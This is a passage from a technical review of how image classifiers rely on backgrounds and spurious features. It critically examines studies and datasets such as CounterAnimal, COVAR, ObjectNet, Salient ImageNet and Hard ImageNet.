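The decline in accuracy with distance is also an average over scenes, and in 76 of the 260 scenes accuracy tended to rise instead. Nature scenes mostly showed the expected decline, while scenes with people, rooms or roads were more likely to show the reverse. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that nature scenes create stronger expectations, because almost anything may turn up in a living room but not on a glacier. This explanation fits poorly with the experiment, since every scene received the same classes of object.

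The choice of distance measure matters even more. The formula gives a plausible reason for the decline. If water adds features that raise the score for "shark", it also raises the scores of classes with similar weights, such as other fish, and does little for a sofa. The scale therefore partly measures how a background's influence spreads among the scores. Accuracy also fell by 13.3 points on average in networks from unrelated families, so the decline isn't an artefact of testing the networks that defined the scale. Scales built from three other networks, with new classifiers trained on top, produced declines of 8 to 12 points. But when Bersch and colleagues ranked the classes by how alike their photographs looked, accuracy fell and then rose to about 2 points above its starting value. Distances in WordNet also gave a U-shaped curve. The steady decline appears only with distances learned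 by training a network to tell classes apart, although the paper's title refers to "semantic distance".

This pattern shows that networks add evidence from the background to evidence from the object, but not that they give the background too much weight. Comparing small and large objects at the same distance would better test whether they do.

### Object evidence that the network fails to use

Bersch and colleagues also looked for signs that a network had recognised an object before giving the wrong answer. If it had, the background would be overriding usable evidence. They studied ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into 196 square patches and processes them in 12 successive blocks. It classifies the picture using an extra element, the CLS token, which collects information from the patches. They applied the final classifier to each patch separately to see which class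 it predicted there.

They sorted 75,000 pictures by the network's prediction and the predictions from individual patches. In "found-but-lost" cases, many patches predicted the object's class but the network's prediction was wrong. The correct class was still among the network's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases, typically in second place, compared with only 37% of "no-detection" cases, where few patches predicted the object's class. In the last block, the patches in found-but-lost cases moved further towards the object's class while the CLS token moved away from it.

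The researchers then tried to recover the lost answers. Their rule replaced the network's first choice with its second when the two scores were close, the patches supporting the second choice formed a more compact cluster, and the two classes were not too similar. It corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. It also happened to fix other errors, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points overall.

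These cases are the most direct sign that a network can have good evidence for an object and still answer wrongly. However, they explain little of the decline in accuracy as scenes became less similar. The number of found-but-lost cases changed only modestly, and no-detection cases accounted for most of the lost accuracy. In those, the background seems to have prevented the network from recognizing the object, rather than overriding a correct recognition. Bersch and colleagues also chose the rule's thresholds on the same pictures they used to measure the gain, which makes the 5.7-point figure optimistic. They found that the rule also raised accuracy in four other vision transformers, but they did not test it on other kinds of network, and they don't claim to have found the cause of the errors.

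It is also uncertain whether a late patch still describes its own part of the picture, because the blocks repeatedly exchange information between patches. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how quickly a cue's influence spreads. They ran a network on a picture containing a cue, such as the background in Waterbirds, and on a matched picture without it. At a chosen layer l, they replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the second picture and let the network finish. The share of the cue's effect that this removes is

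W_l = (z − z_l) / (z − z₀)

where z is the score of the original answer with the cue present, z₀ is its score when the cue is missing from the picture, and z_l is its score after the replacement. A value of 1 means that the replacement undoes the cue's whole effect, and 0 means that it undoes none.

The value was high in early layers and later fell sharply. In 86% to 93% of cases it stayed low from some layer onwards, starting at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, the influence of the background had spread to other locations, including those that cover the bird. Wang and Lu write in their subtitle that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", which is easy to misread because the network had already processed the cue when they replaced the values. Removing the background from the picture beforehand removes its effect completely, by the definition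 of W. Wang and Lu also kept only cases in which the cue had raised the score of the network's answer, so the results don't show how common such reliance is.

For ViT-B/16, the median point was 57% of the way through the model on Waterbirds and 62% on UrbanCars, a similar dataset of cars. Bersch and colleagues read the patches in the last four of the 12 blocks, which begin two-thirds of the way through. If influence spreads at the same rate in their pictures, a patch's reading may favour the object at that stage because of information from elsewhere, and a patch on the object may already be influenced by the background.

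## What happens to accuracy when natural backgrounds change

Unedited photographs taken in new settings contain no pasted objects, holes or painted-in scenery, so editing cannot explain a classifier's errors on them. But other things usually change with the setting. An animal photographed in a new place may also be farther away, in a different pose or in worse light, as at the camera traps in the American Southwest. A fall in accuracy combines all these effects, and finding the background's share takes further tests.

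### ObjectNet's new rooms and angles

Andrei Barbu, David Mayo and colleagues released ObjectNet in 2019 to test networks on objects outside their usual settings. They paid people to photograph household objects at home and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. ObjectNet has about 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet classes. On those classes, standard networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

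Barbu and colleagues varied background, viewpoint and rotation together, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure reliance on the background. A network that didn't use the background could still misclassify a chair lying on its back.

Ali Borji's *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021) re-tested networks on ObjectNet, using only the contents of a box around the labelled object. The original test had used the whole photographs, which often show several objects. Accuracy improved by around 20 to 30% but stayed far below the level on ImageNet.

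Cropping removes the background but also enlarges the object, so the improvement Borji found could come from either change or from both. Many networks shrink every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so a mug that spans a tenth of the picture is only about 22 pixels wide. A tight crop makes it ten times as wide.

### How CounterAnimal chose its backgrounds

CounterAnimal was designed to isolate the background in natural photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built it in four steps:

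1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people record sightings of wildlife.
2. They discarded mislabelled, damaged and ambiguous photographs, along with those in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame.
3. They sorted the rest by hand into 14 kinds of background, such as snow, grass and sky.
4. They ran a CLIP model on every photograph, asking it to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group, and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

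This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Other researchers often call the two groups "common" and "rare", and Wang and colleagues themselves describe the hard backgrounds as less common. But they assigned the groups by CLIP's accuracy, not by counting how often each background occurs. Some of the hard backgrounds are ordinary places for the animal to be:

| Animal | CLIP's accuracy on the easy background | CLIP's accuracy on the hard background |
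|---|---|---|
| Vulture | 88% (sky) | 42% (tree) |
| Dung beetle | 57% (earth) | 17% (hand) |
| Polar bear | 98% (snow) | 71% (grass) |
| Black swan | 94% (water) | 69% (earth) |
| Flamingo | 80% (water) | 55% (sky) |

The CLIP model used to select the photographs scored 67.13% on the easy ones and 36.95% on the hard ones, a drop of 30 points. The drop ranged from 9.39 to 24.20 points for 20 other CLIP models and from 7.65 to 20.31 points for 15 networks trained on ImageNet. So the hard photographs were harder for all the classifiers Wang and colleagues tested, not just the one used to select them.

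Selecting the best and worst groups creates a gap even if backgrounds have no effect. Suppose an animal has 130 photographs on each of three backgrounds, and CLIP has a 50% chance of classifying each one correctly. The standard error of each group's accuracy is √(0.25/130), or 4.4 points. The best and worst of three such groups differ by about 1.7 standard errors on average, or about 7 points, which exceeds the 5% threshold. Testing another model doesn't fully remove this bias. If the hard group happens to contain more awkwardly posed animals, other models will also be less accurate on it.

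A 30-point drop is far too large to be due to chance alone, but the procedure would detect any lasting difference between the groups, whatever its cause.

Wang and colleagues conclude that networks trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP is. But they chose the photographs based on CLIP's failures, and a set based on an ImageNet network's failures might favour CLIP. The difference also shrinks between models that are about equally accurate on the easy photographs. A CLIP model that scored 89.29% on the easy photographs dropped 9.39 points, while an ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt that scored 89.12% dropped 7.65. Among less accurate models, a CLIP model that scored 73.08% dropped 16.52 points, while VGG-11, an older ImageNet network, scored 73.37% and dropped 17.25.

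Larger CLIP models had smaller drops in accuracy. Among those trained on the same two billion captioned images, the drop shrank from 24.20 points for the smallest model to 10.61 for the largest. Enlarging the training set alone did not reliably reduce the drop, but filtering it for quality did. One mid-sized design lost 20.00 points when trained on the two billion unfiltered images and 14.42 when trained on a filtered set of similar size.

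Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem about why CLIP would learn backgrounds. In a simplified linear version of CLIP, the object provides a signal of average strength 1 with variance σ², and the background provides a less noisy signal of average strength μ. If the two almost always agree in training and

μ ≥ 1 + σ²/2

then the trained model is wrong on roughly half or more of the pictures in which they disagree. The theorem assumes a background signal that is both stronger and cleaner than the object's, so it explains what would follow from such a background without showing that grass or snow is one.

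### How much of the drop comes from the background

CLIP's 46-point drop on vultures could come from the change in background or the change in the bird's outline, because a vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) raise the same objection about flamingos in *Concept Regions Matter*, because the birds' poses differ between the two groups. They tried to trace each error to the part of the picture that produced it.

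The method groups a picture's patches into seven clusters by similarity. It then blocks each cluster in turn from contributing to CLIP's summary of the picture and records how far the match with the predicted class name falls. This produces a map of the regions that support the prediction. If the map for a wrong answer overlaps more with the background than with the foreground, the error counts as background-driven. The remaining errors count as fine-grained confusion, such as mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah, if GPT-4o judges from the names of the correct and predicted classes that they look alike.

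By this measure, the background caused 6.23% of CLIP's errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. Agarwal and colleagues don't state clearly that these are percentages of errors rather than of all photographs, but they must be, because fine-grained confusion accounts for another 60.4% over the whole collection, and CLIP misclassified only 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. As a share of all photographs, background-driven errors are about 2.0% in the easy group (0.0623 × 32.1) and 3.4% in the hard group (0.0726 × 46.6). They account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups, or roughly a tenth.

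That estimate is probably too low, because an error can be a fine-grained confusion and still depend on the background. If CLIP gives two similar birds almost equal probability, snow or grass can determine which one it picks, yet a map of the evidence for that choice will mostly cover the bird. Agarwal and colleagues also count other prominent objects, such as a bucket, as foreground, so they don't classify errors caused by those objects as background errors.

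The blocking may also come too late. The 2025 paper describes blocking at every layer of the network, but the supplement to the published version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), describes it only in the final block. Wang and Lu found with Waterbirds that the background's influence has often spread by then to patches that cover the bird.

Another approach is to remove the background and see whether the gap disappears. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation program to outline everything in each photograph. They kept the animal, replaced the rest with grey, and enlarged the result to fill the frame. For a large CLIP model, the gap between the two groups fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. For some other CLIP models it barely changed, and it stayed above 5 points for all of them. They conclude that much of the gap exists because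 the hard photographs are harder to classify even without their backgrounds.

They picked the outline that gave the correct class the highest probability, which a real classifier could not do. This hardly affects the result, since a method that picked the outline without knowing the class left a similar gap of 8.8 points. The enlargement matters more because, if the animals in the hard group are smaller, enlarging them would narrow the gap even if the background had no influence. The 6.5-point reduction may therefore overstate how much of the gap is due to the background.

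Janouskova and colleagues compare against rectangular crops, which keep some background in the corners. The table combines their accuracies with the gaps from Rubinstein and colleagues.

| Classifier | Gap on whole photographs | Gap after treatment | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 15.0 | 8.5 | Grey background and zoom |
| AlphaCLIP | 17.0 | 15.2 | Background visible, object marked |
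| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 15.6 | 11.5 | Crop |
| SigLIP2 | 9.5 | 7.9 | Crop |
| EVA-02 | 8.2 | 8.0 | Crop |

AlphaCLIP receives the background as well as an extra channel that marks the object, so its remaining gap is weak evidence that the animals themselves are harder to classify. In the other four results, most of the gap remains when little or no background is left. The background's share of the gap ranges from almost nothing for EVA-02, the most accurate on whole photographs, to a little over two-fifths for CLIP. The background does affect some classifiers, but the full CounterAnimal drop is not a sound measure of that effect. Papers still use it that way, including *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representations, which presents the drop as evidence that CLIP partly relies on context.

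The animals in CounterAnimal fill most of the frame, so a good classifier should seldom need the background to recognise them. Where grey backgrounds help, that is a sign that the classifier relies too much on the background, although similar species can be hard to tell apart even at close range.

### Changing the background with an image generator

Agarwal and colleagues built a test set, COVAR, to vary one property at a time. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, including a living room, a desert and a railway track. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on the resulting 33,000 images than on the originals.

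The change in accuracy varied widely between classes around the average. Accuracy fell by more than 50% for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels, which are small brown birds that live beside streams. It hardly fell for chimpanzees and warplanes, which look distinctive anywhere. It also fell little or not at all for sea anemones, although almost all photographs of them are taken underwater. A strong link between a class and its setting therefore doesn't guarantee that CLIP depends on that link.

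The fall is larger than most of the CounterAnimal drops, but it includes any damage from the editing. In a study, 41 participants gave the edited pictures 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object. That rules out gross damage, but a participant could easily miss a change in a lizard's scales that matters for telling species apart. COVAR also has no control set of objects edited into new examples of their usual setting. The BG-gap provides this control for pasted objects. Some of COVAR's combinations, such as a shark in a living room, will rarely occur in a photograph.

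COVAR also exposes a weakness in the method for finding the cause of errors. CLIP misclassified 47.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds, and the method attributed 15.6% of those errors (7.5% of all the pictures) to the background. On the original photographs, CLIP's error rate was about 24%. If the background caused 9.1% of those errors, as it did on ImageNet as a whole, it led to errors on about 2.2% of the originals. On that assumption, the method attributes only about 5 points of the 24-point drop in accuracy to the background.

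Yet Agarwal and colleagues meant to change only the background. Either the editing did a lot of damage or the method misses most errors that a new background causes. It could easily miss them when the old background had helped the model. For example, without the stream, CLIP may confuse a water ouzel with another brown bird while the map still highlights the bird. If the method misses such errors, the small percentages on CounterAnimal would be unreliable too.

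Further versions of each picture changed the object's size, angle or position:

| Version | Accuracy | Share of errors attributed to background |
|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| Also cropped around the centre | 54.8% | 13.1% |
| Also rotated | 42.6% | 16.0% |
| Also seen from a new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| Also made smaller | 25.0% | 33.9% |

A new viewpoint halved CLIP's accuracy, but the background's share of the errors changed little. This gives reason to doubt that room backgrounds caused most of the drop on ObjectNet, where viewpoint and rotation also varied. However, a program generated the new viewpoints by estimating the unseen sides of each object, and its mistakes probably lowered CLIP's accuracy.

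Agarwal and colleagues also made the object smaller by extending the scenery around it to as much as eight times the original size. This was just as damaging, and the background's share of errors more than doubled. Background-driven errors rose from 7.5% to 25.4% of all pictures. Shrinking the object left CLIP with less detail to use and more background that could mislead it. For example, CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track at normal size but labelled it a "freight car" when it was small.

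### Removing the background or zooming in

Janouskova and colleagues tested cropping on a wide range of natural photographs with RCOR, a method that requires no prior information about where the object is or what it might be. The OWLv2 detector proposes boxes and gives each an objectness score w, which measures how much the contents look like an object of any kind. RCOR keeps the highest-scoring box and any others that score above 0.2. A classifier then labels the contents of each remaining box with confidence p, and RCOR selects the crop with the largest w × p.

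It also runs the classifier on the whole photograph, which gives an answer with confidence p_F. The crop's answer wins if

w × p > w₁ × p_F

where w₁ is the highest objectness score in the photograph. Otherwise the answer for the whole photograph stands. Suppose one crop has an objectness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, and another has 0.8 and 0.5. The first wins with 0.45 against 0.40. If the classifier is 60% confident about the whole photograph, that answer scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and overrules the crop. Nothing in the rule estimates whether the background is reliable. It assumes that a classifier misled by the background will be less confident than one that sees the object clearly, which is often but not always true.

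The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers on whole photographs, followed by the change in percentage points for each alternative. ConvNeXt was trained on ImageNet and SigLIP2 on captioned images. The centre crop trims the edges of every photograph regardless of where the object is. Janouskova and colleagues report it only for ConvNeXt.

| Test set | ConvNeXt, whole | Centre crop | Object crop | Combined | SigLIP2, whole | Object crop | Combined |
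|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.35% | +0.54 | −0.12 | +1.03 | 82.12% | −4.97 | +0.29 |
| ImageNet, cleaned labels | 93.12% | +0.23 | −0.24 | +0.74 | 92.22% | −4.34 | +0.15 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.97% | +1.32 | +0.96 | +2.01 | 76.15% | −4.28 | +0.68 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.33% | 0.00 | −4.93 | 0.00 | 74.40% | −17.07 | −1.33 |
| CounterAnimal, easy | 87.26% | +2.43 | +1.89 | +2.70 | 91.95% | −0.99 | +0.63 |
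| CounterAnimal, hard | 71.62% | +5.06 | +6.02 | +6.07 | 82.42% | +0.60 | +1.89 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.36% | +3.41 | +19.63 | +15.28 | 60.93% | +3.70 | +4.94 |
| ObjectNet | 25.70% | +11.83 | +13.55 | +12.16 | 60.68% | −1.24 | +3.32 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.89% | −0.21 | +2.64 | +2.94 | 85.56% | −3.84 | +0.51 |

ImageNetV2 is a newer set of images collected the same way as ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because classifiers misclassified them, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renderings.

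Janouskova and colleagues attribute the large gains on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A to removing unusual or misleading backgrounds. On ObjectNet, however, the centre crop achieves 11.83 points of the 13.55-point gain without locating the object, so locating it adds less than two points. The crop removes some of the background but leaves most of the room visible, so the main benefit probably comes from making the object larger. Centre cropping is also the usual way to test ImageNet networks, and Janouskova and colleagues left it out of their whole-photograph baseline, which makes the improvement over that baseline look bigger.

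On the hard CounterAnimal photographs, the centre crop also provides 5.06 of the 6.02 points. On ImageNet-A, however, the centre crop gains only 3.41 points, compared with 19.63 for the object crop. Locating the object therefore matters on these photographs, but it could help by enlarging small objects near the edge, excluding other objects that the classifier might name instead, or removing misleading scenery.

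Separating the effects of background and object size would require one test that blanks out the background without enlarging the object, and another that enlarges the object without losing the background. Bersch and colleagues came close to the first test by using plain backgrounds, but cutting out the objects may also have lowered accuracy. COVAR's smaller objects provide a rough reverse of the second test, and the results also suggest that size has a large effect.

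SigLIP2's small loss on ObjectNet is also a poor measure of the effect of removing the background, because the choice of box can turn the loss into a gain. When Janouskova and colleagues used the box with the highest objectness score, SigLIP2 gained 3.00 points on ObjectNet instead of losing 1.24. The same rule did worse on ImageNet, 74.99% against 77.15%.

Crops can fail in other ways on Hard ImageNet, where objects are closely tied to their settings. ConvNeXt scored 81.33% on whole photographs and 76.40% on crops. Janouskova and colleagues suspected that the detector was choosing the wrong objects, so they gave it the correct class to let it find the right ones. Accuracy on crops then fell to 66.27%, apparently because the wrong crops had contained useful context. A copy of ConvNeXt trained further on object crops scored 80.93% on the correctly located objects, almost as high as the original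 network's score on whole photographs.

Most of the 15-point loss therefore came from what the original network had learned to use rather than a lack of information in the objects. Still, combining the retrained network's prediction for the crop with the original network's prediction for the whole photograph raised accuracy to 85.47%. Ensembling may explain some of that gain, but the gain is also consistent with the background adding information that the object lacked.

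Cropping helped EVA-02, a larger network, less than it helped ConvNeXt. EVA-02's accuracy rose 4.38 points on ObjectNet but only 0.25 on ImageNet-A, and it fell 1.49 points on ImageNet and 2.20 on the hard CounterAnimal photographs. ConvNeXt's very large improvements are therefore a poor guide to how much cropping helps stronger classifiers.

### Harmful, neutral and useful backgrounds

Backgrounds reduce accuracy most when they are closely tied to the label in training and that tie is reversed in later images. Spawrious, a dataset of computer-generated dog pictures, deliberately pairs each breed with one type of background in training and a different one in the test. Janouskova and colleagues report that a ConvNeXt scored 37.91% when trained on whole pictures and 94.31% when trained on crops. Combining the crop and the whole picture, a method designed to limit the harm from backgrounds,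 gave 82.95%, still below crops alone.

SigLIP2, which had not trained on Spawrious, scored 95.33% on the whole pictures and gained only 1.13 points from cropping, so the test pictures are not especially difficult. ConvNeXt failed because it had learned a rule from its training set that did not hold in the test set.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses natural photographs from CounterAnimal to build training sets in which each of two similar animals, such as a ptarmigan and a prairie chicken, appears in only one setting. Most of the test photographs show each animal in the other's setting. A classifier that relies on the background will fail badly, but the test measures its response to a perfect correlation between animal and background, and ImageNet seldom contains such correlations.

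Less extreme background changes often reduce accuracy only slightly. CLIP scored 88.36% on NICO, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in different contexts, and the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports notable drops for only a few classes. One of these was cars in water, some of which CLIP classified as ships.

A background is neutral when it carries no information about the label. Stanford Dogs is close to this case because its breeds have no obvious link to their surroundings. Training on crops still raised ConvNeXt's accuracy there from 72.42% to 77.51%, though it lowered SigLIP2's by half a percentage point. The extra detail in an enlarged dog explains ConvNeXt's gain better than the removal of misleading backgrounds, which is an unlikely cause.

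A background remains useful when it is still linked to the label in the new photographs and the object is hard to identify. Fungi meet both conditions. On FungiTastic, a collection of natural photographs of fungus species, ConvNeXt scored 47.57% on whole photographs and 44.96% after training on crops. BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for living things, fell from 18.58% to 13.64%. Janouskova and colleagues suggest that the surroundings indicate where a species grows. They also note that the detector locates fungi less precisely and that a crop can exclude other specimens of the same species, so the lower scores may not be due only to the loss of background.

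The advantage is also inconsistent. In the experiment with habitat records, the network scored 43.5% on whole photographs, slightly less than on crops. The written habitat records did help, so the surroundings held information about the species that the network had not extracted from the pixels.

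## How often a feature called spurious is a legitimate cue

A bird feeder is a legitimate cue for "hummingbird" if it helps when the bird is hard to make out, keeps helping in photographs from other sources, and doesn't outweigh another animal in clear view. Several teams have counted spurious features in ImageNet, but their counts depend on how they defined "spurious", and none tested whether the features were legitimate in this sense.

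### Five definitions and four cases

Bell and Wang examined how 287 machine learning papers judge whether a correlation is spurious. Many papers used more than one standard.

| Why the correlation counts as spurious | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold in new data | 126 (44%) |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| It causes social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| A person would not use it | 53 (18%) |
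| It is not causal | 12 (4%) |

The standard statisticians use for calling a feature spurious is the least common. In image classification, "irrelevant" usually means outside the object, and Bell and Wang object that this depends on which labels exist. They show an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet has a class for scuba divers but none for anglers, so only the fish counts as relevant. They also point out that researchers who require a correlation to hold in new data rarely specify which data, and no correlation would hold in every possible dataset.

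The next table applies the five standards to four cases. The watermark is a photographer's signature that appears on pictures of only one class.

| Standard | Feeder, hummingbird | Water, water bird | Snow, snow leopard | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not causal | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Spurious | Spurious |
| Outside the object | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
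| Fails in new photographs | Depends on the place | Seldom | Depends on place and season | Spurious |
| Unlike human use | Not spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious | Spurious |
| Socially harmful | Not spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Hanging up a feeder may attract a hummingbird to the garden, so the feeder is causal if the question is whether a hummingbird is present. It is not causal if the question is which bird this is, because a feeder doesn't change a bird's species. The same applies to digging a pond. Even so, all four features are spurious if the test is whether they lie outside the object, but only the watermark is spurious if the test is whether a person would use them.

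*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Its examples are water, where water birds do spend more time, and a signature whose correlation comes only from how the data were collected. The paper treats both as spurious if the task is to classify a bird by its own characteristics, however strong the correlation. Water would become relevant if the task were to classify birds by habitat.

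The origin of a correlation is a better guide to its legitimacy than the label "spurious", because a correlation that exists in the world is more likely to hold in new photographs. Hummingbird feeders are a mixed case. Hummingbirds do visit feeders, but sampling made the correlation look perfect. ImageNet's organisers searched for photographs by class name, and the 1,000 classes include "hummingbird" but not "bird feeder", so pictures of empty feeders had little chance of getting in. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that hummingbird feeders appear in the training set only in images labelled "hummingbird".

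### Counting features outside the object

Singla and Feizi (2021) made the first large count in *Salient ImageNet*. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to pixels, because the neurons of such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each class, they chose the five neurons in the next-to-last layer that contributed most to the class's score. Five online workers judged each neuron after seeing the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and altered copies that exaggerated the pattern. The neuron counted as spurious for that class if most workers placed the pattern in the background or on a separate object, and as core if most placed it on the main object.

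In 232 classes, workers judged 160 of 1,160 neurons spurious. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the count to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious neurons out of 5,000. About one in eight of the most important features therefore lay outside the object, and these were in 357 classes.

This rule does not distinguish a watermark from a habitat, so the count includes legitimate cues. Most of the 630 seem to respond to real things rather than to accidents of how the images were collected. One neuron that responds to mountains is spurious for alpine ibex, marmots and skis but core for valleys and volcanoes. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) found that 63.8% of the spurious features are core for some other class. That percentage may be somewhat too high, because the network has only 2,048 such neurons for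 1,000 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues also noticed that some neurons serve several classes whose images look quite different.

Singla and Feizi also tested how much networks use these features by adding random noise to parts of photographs. A standard ResNet-50 classified drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when noise covered any one of the spurious features, such as the water, and by at most 4.6 points when noise covered a core feature, such as the head. Across classes, noise on spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four networks about as much as noise on core regions did, and Singla and Feizi concluded that networks don't distinguish between the two.

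A better version of the test contradicts that conclusion. The original masks for spurious features often covered part of the object, and the two averages came from different photographs. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi enlarged the core masks to cover more of the object, treated everything else as surroundings and used the same photographs for both measurements. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 7.8 points when they added noise to the surroundings and by 34.6 points when they added it to the object. All 42 networks they tested lost more accuracy from noise on the object. However, the photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so most of the networks had already been trained on them.

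### Classes with strong background cues

For 15 classes, including skis, snorkels, seat belts, hockey pucks, howler monkeys and baseball players, all five neurons were spurious. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) had workers outline the objects in these classes, then removed each object in the three ways used for ImageNet-9, but with grey instead of black. With each method, a small vision transformer still chose the original class out of 1,000 more than half the time, several times its rate on 20 more typical classes.

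This shows strong reliance on the surroundings, but not that the reliance is a mistake. The objects are unusually small and off-centre, and the standard ImageNet test crop sometimes cuts them out entirely. When it does, a network can find the expected label only from the surroundings. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that background cues also tend to be stronger across ImageNet in pictures with smaller objects. An ideal classifier would also use the background most in such pictures.

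Where the object ends is also debatable for some of these classes. A space bar is a plain strip of plastic that people recognize by the surrounding keyboard, and a field and bat help make someone a baseball player. Yet these cues are not always necessary. In the cropping experiments on the same 15 classes, a ConvNeXt retrained on the objects alone was almost as accurate as the original network on whole photographs.

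Wang, Moayeri and colleagues tested how spurious features affect accuracy on unedited photographs. For each of the 357 classes, they ranked the validation images by how strongly they activated the class's spurious neurons, then compared accuracy on the ten highest and ten lowest. Across 89 networks, accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on the images with the weakest cues. Some of that difference comes from reliance on the cues, but some may come from the objects, since an otter on land looks different from one in water.

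In 15.7% of the classes, networks were less accurate when the cue was strong. The largest drop was for "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images with the strongest cues, which often show much of the car. In the five classes with the largest drops, 80% of the images with the strongest cues contained objects from several ImageNet classes, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. A network that predicts "sports car" for a picture of a sports car and its wheel is marked wrong only because ImageNet accepts one label per image. These drops therefore overstate the harm the cues do.

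### Features that trigger a class by themselves

Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter standard. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent. This sense of harm is unrelated to the social harm in Bell and Wang's survey.

They also started from a network trained to resist small changes, but they looked at combinations of neurons. For each class, they found the main ways in which its training photographs differ inside the network, using principal component analysis. The score of class k for image x is then

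f_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

where each α is the contribution of one component. One component for "hummingbird" responds to feeders. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and another 15% show part of one.

To choose components for inspection, they took the 128 along which the photographs varied most and generated a picture for each, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase α. They kept the ten components per class whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

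1. The generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object.
2. The five training photographs with the highest α consistently showed that same thing.
3. Heatmaps of the component lay mainly off the class object.

The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person removed the doubtful ones, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

| Count | Features inspected | Judged spurious | Classes affected |
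|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 1,160 | 160 (13.8%) | 93 of 232 |
| Singla and colleagues | 5,000 | 630 (12.6%) | 357 of 1,000 |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 10,000 | 322 (3.2%) | 233 of 1,000 |

The stricter rule probably explains much of the drop from 12.6% to 3.2%, but the researchers also inspected different things. Both methods miss features. Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of their classes for further testing, and the earlier count had found no spurious feature in 46 of them, including "hummingbird". If the earlier count found the same share of all affected classes, 54%, the true number would be about 660 rather than 357. This estimate is rough because the 100 classes were not a random sample and the two methods may have found different features in the same class.

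Neuhaus and colleagues then checked the features against real photographs. For each of the 100 classes, they searched nine million images from another collection, OpenImages, for pictures that activated the spurious component, and kept 75. Two people had to agree that each picture showed the feature without the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to give it the class's label.

For the hummingbird class, a classifier's score is the chance that it gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random photograph of a hummingbird than to a random photograph of the feature without the bird. A score of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the average score over the 100 classes for two network designs with different training. The larger version of ImageNet has about 21,000 classes.

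| Network | 1,000 classes only | 21,000 classes, then 1,000 | 21,000 classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |

The network used to find the features scored only 0.630. More accurate networks generally scored higher, and EVA-G, a very large one, reached 0.919. These scores don't measure how often a classifier labels an ordinary feeder as a hummingbird, because the researchers kept only pictures that at least two classifiers had already misclassified.

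*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) later included 50 of the same features in a test of CLIP. CLIP resisted spurious cues better when it matched images to written class names than when a classifier trained on labelled photographs used CLIP's image features. This suggests the classifier learned many of these correlations from the labelled photographs. Matching to names did worse on ambiguous words such as "crane".

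*SpurLens* (2025) tested five multimodal language models on the same 100 classes. GPT-4 suggested 32 possible cues for each class, and the paper reports the largest gap in recognition between photographs with a strong cue and those with a weak one. Across the models, this gap ranged from 5.3 to 22.0 points for tench, with cues such as nets, reeds and fishing rods, and from 0 to 6.7 points for indigo buntings. The largest of 32 gaps will often be above zero even if no cue matters, so a small gap is weak evidence that a model relies on the cue.

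### When "hummingbird" is the wrong answer for a feeder

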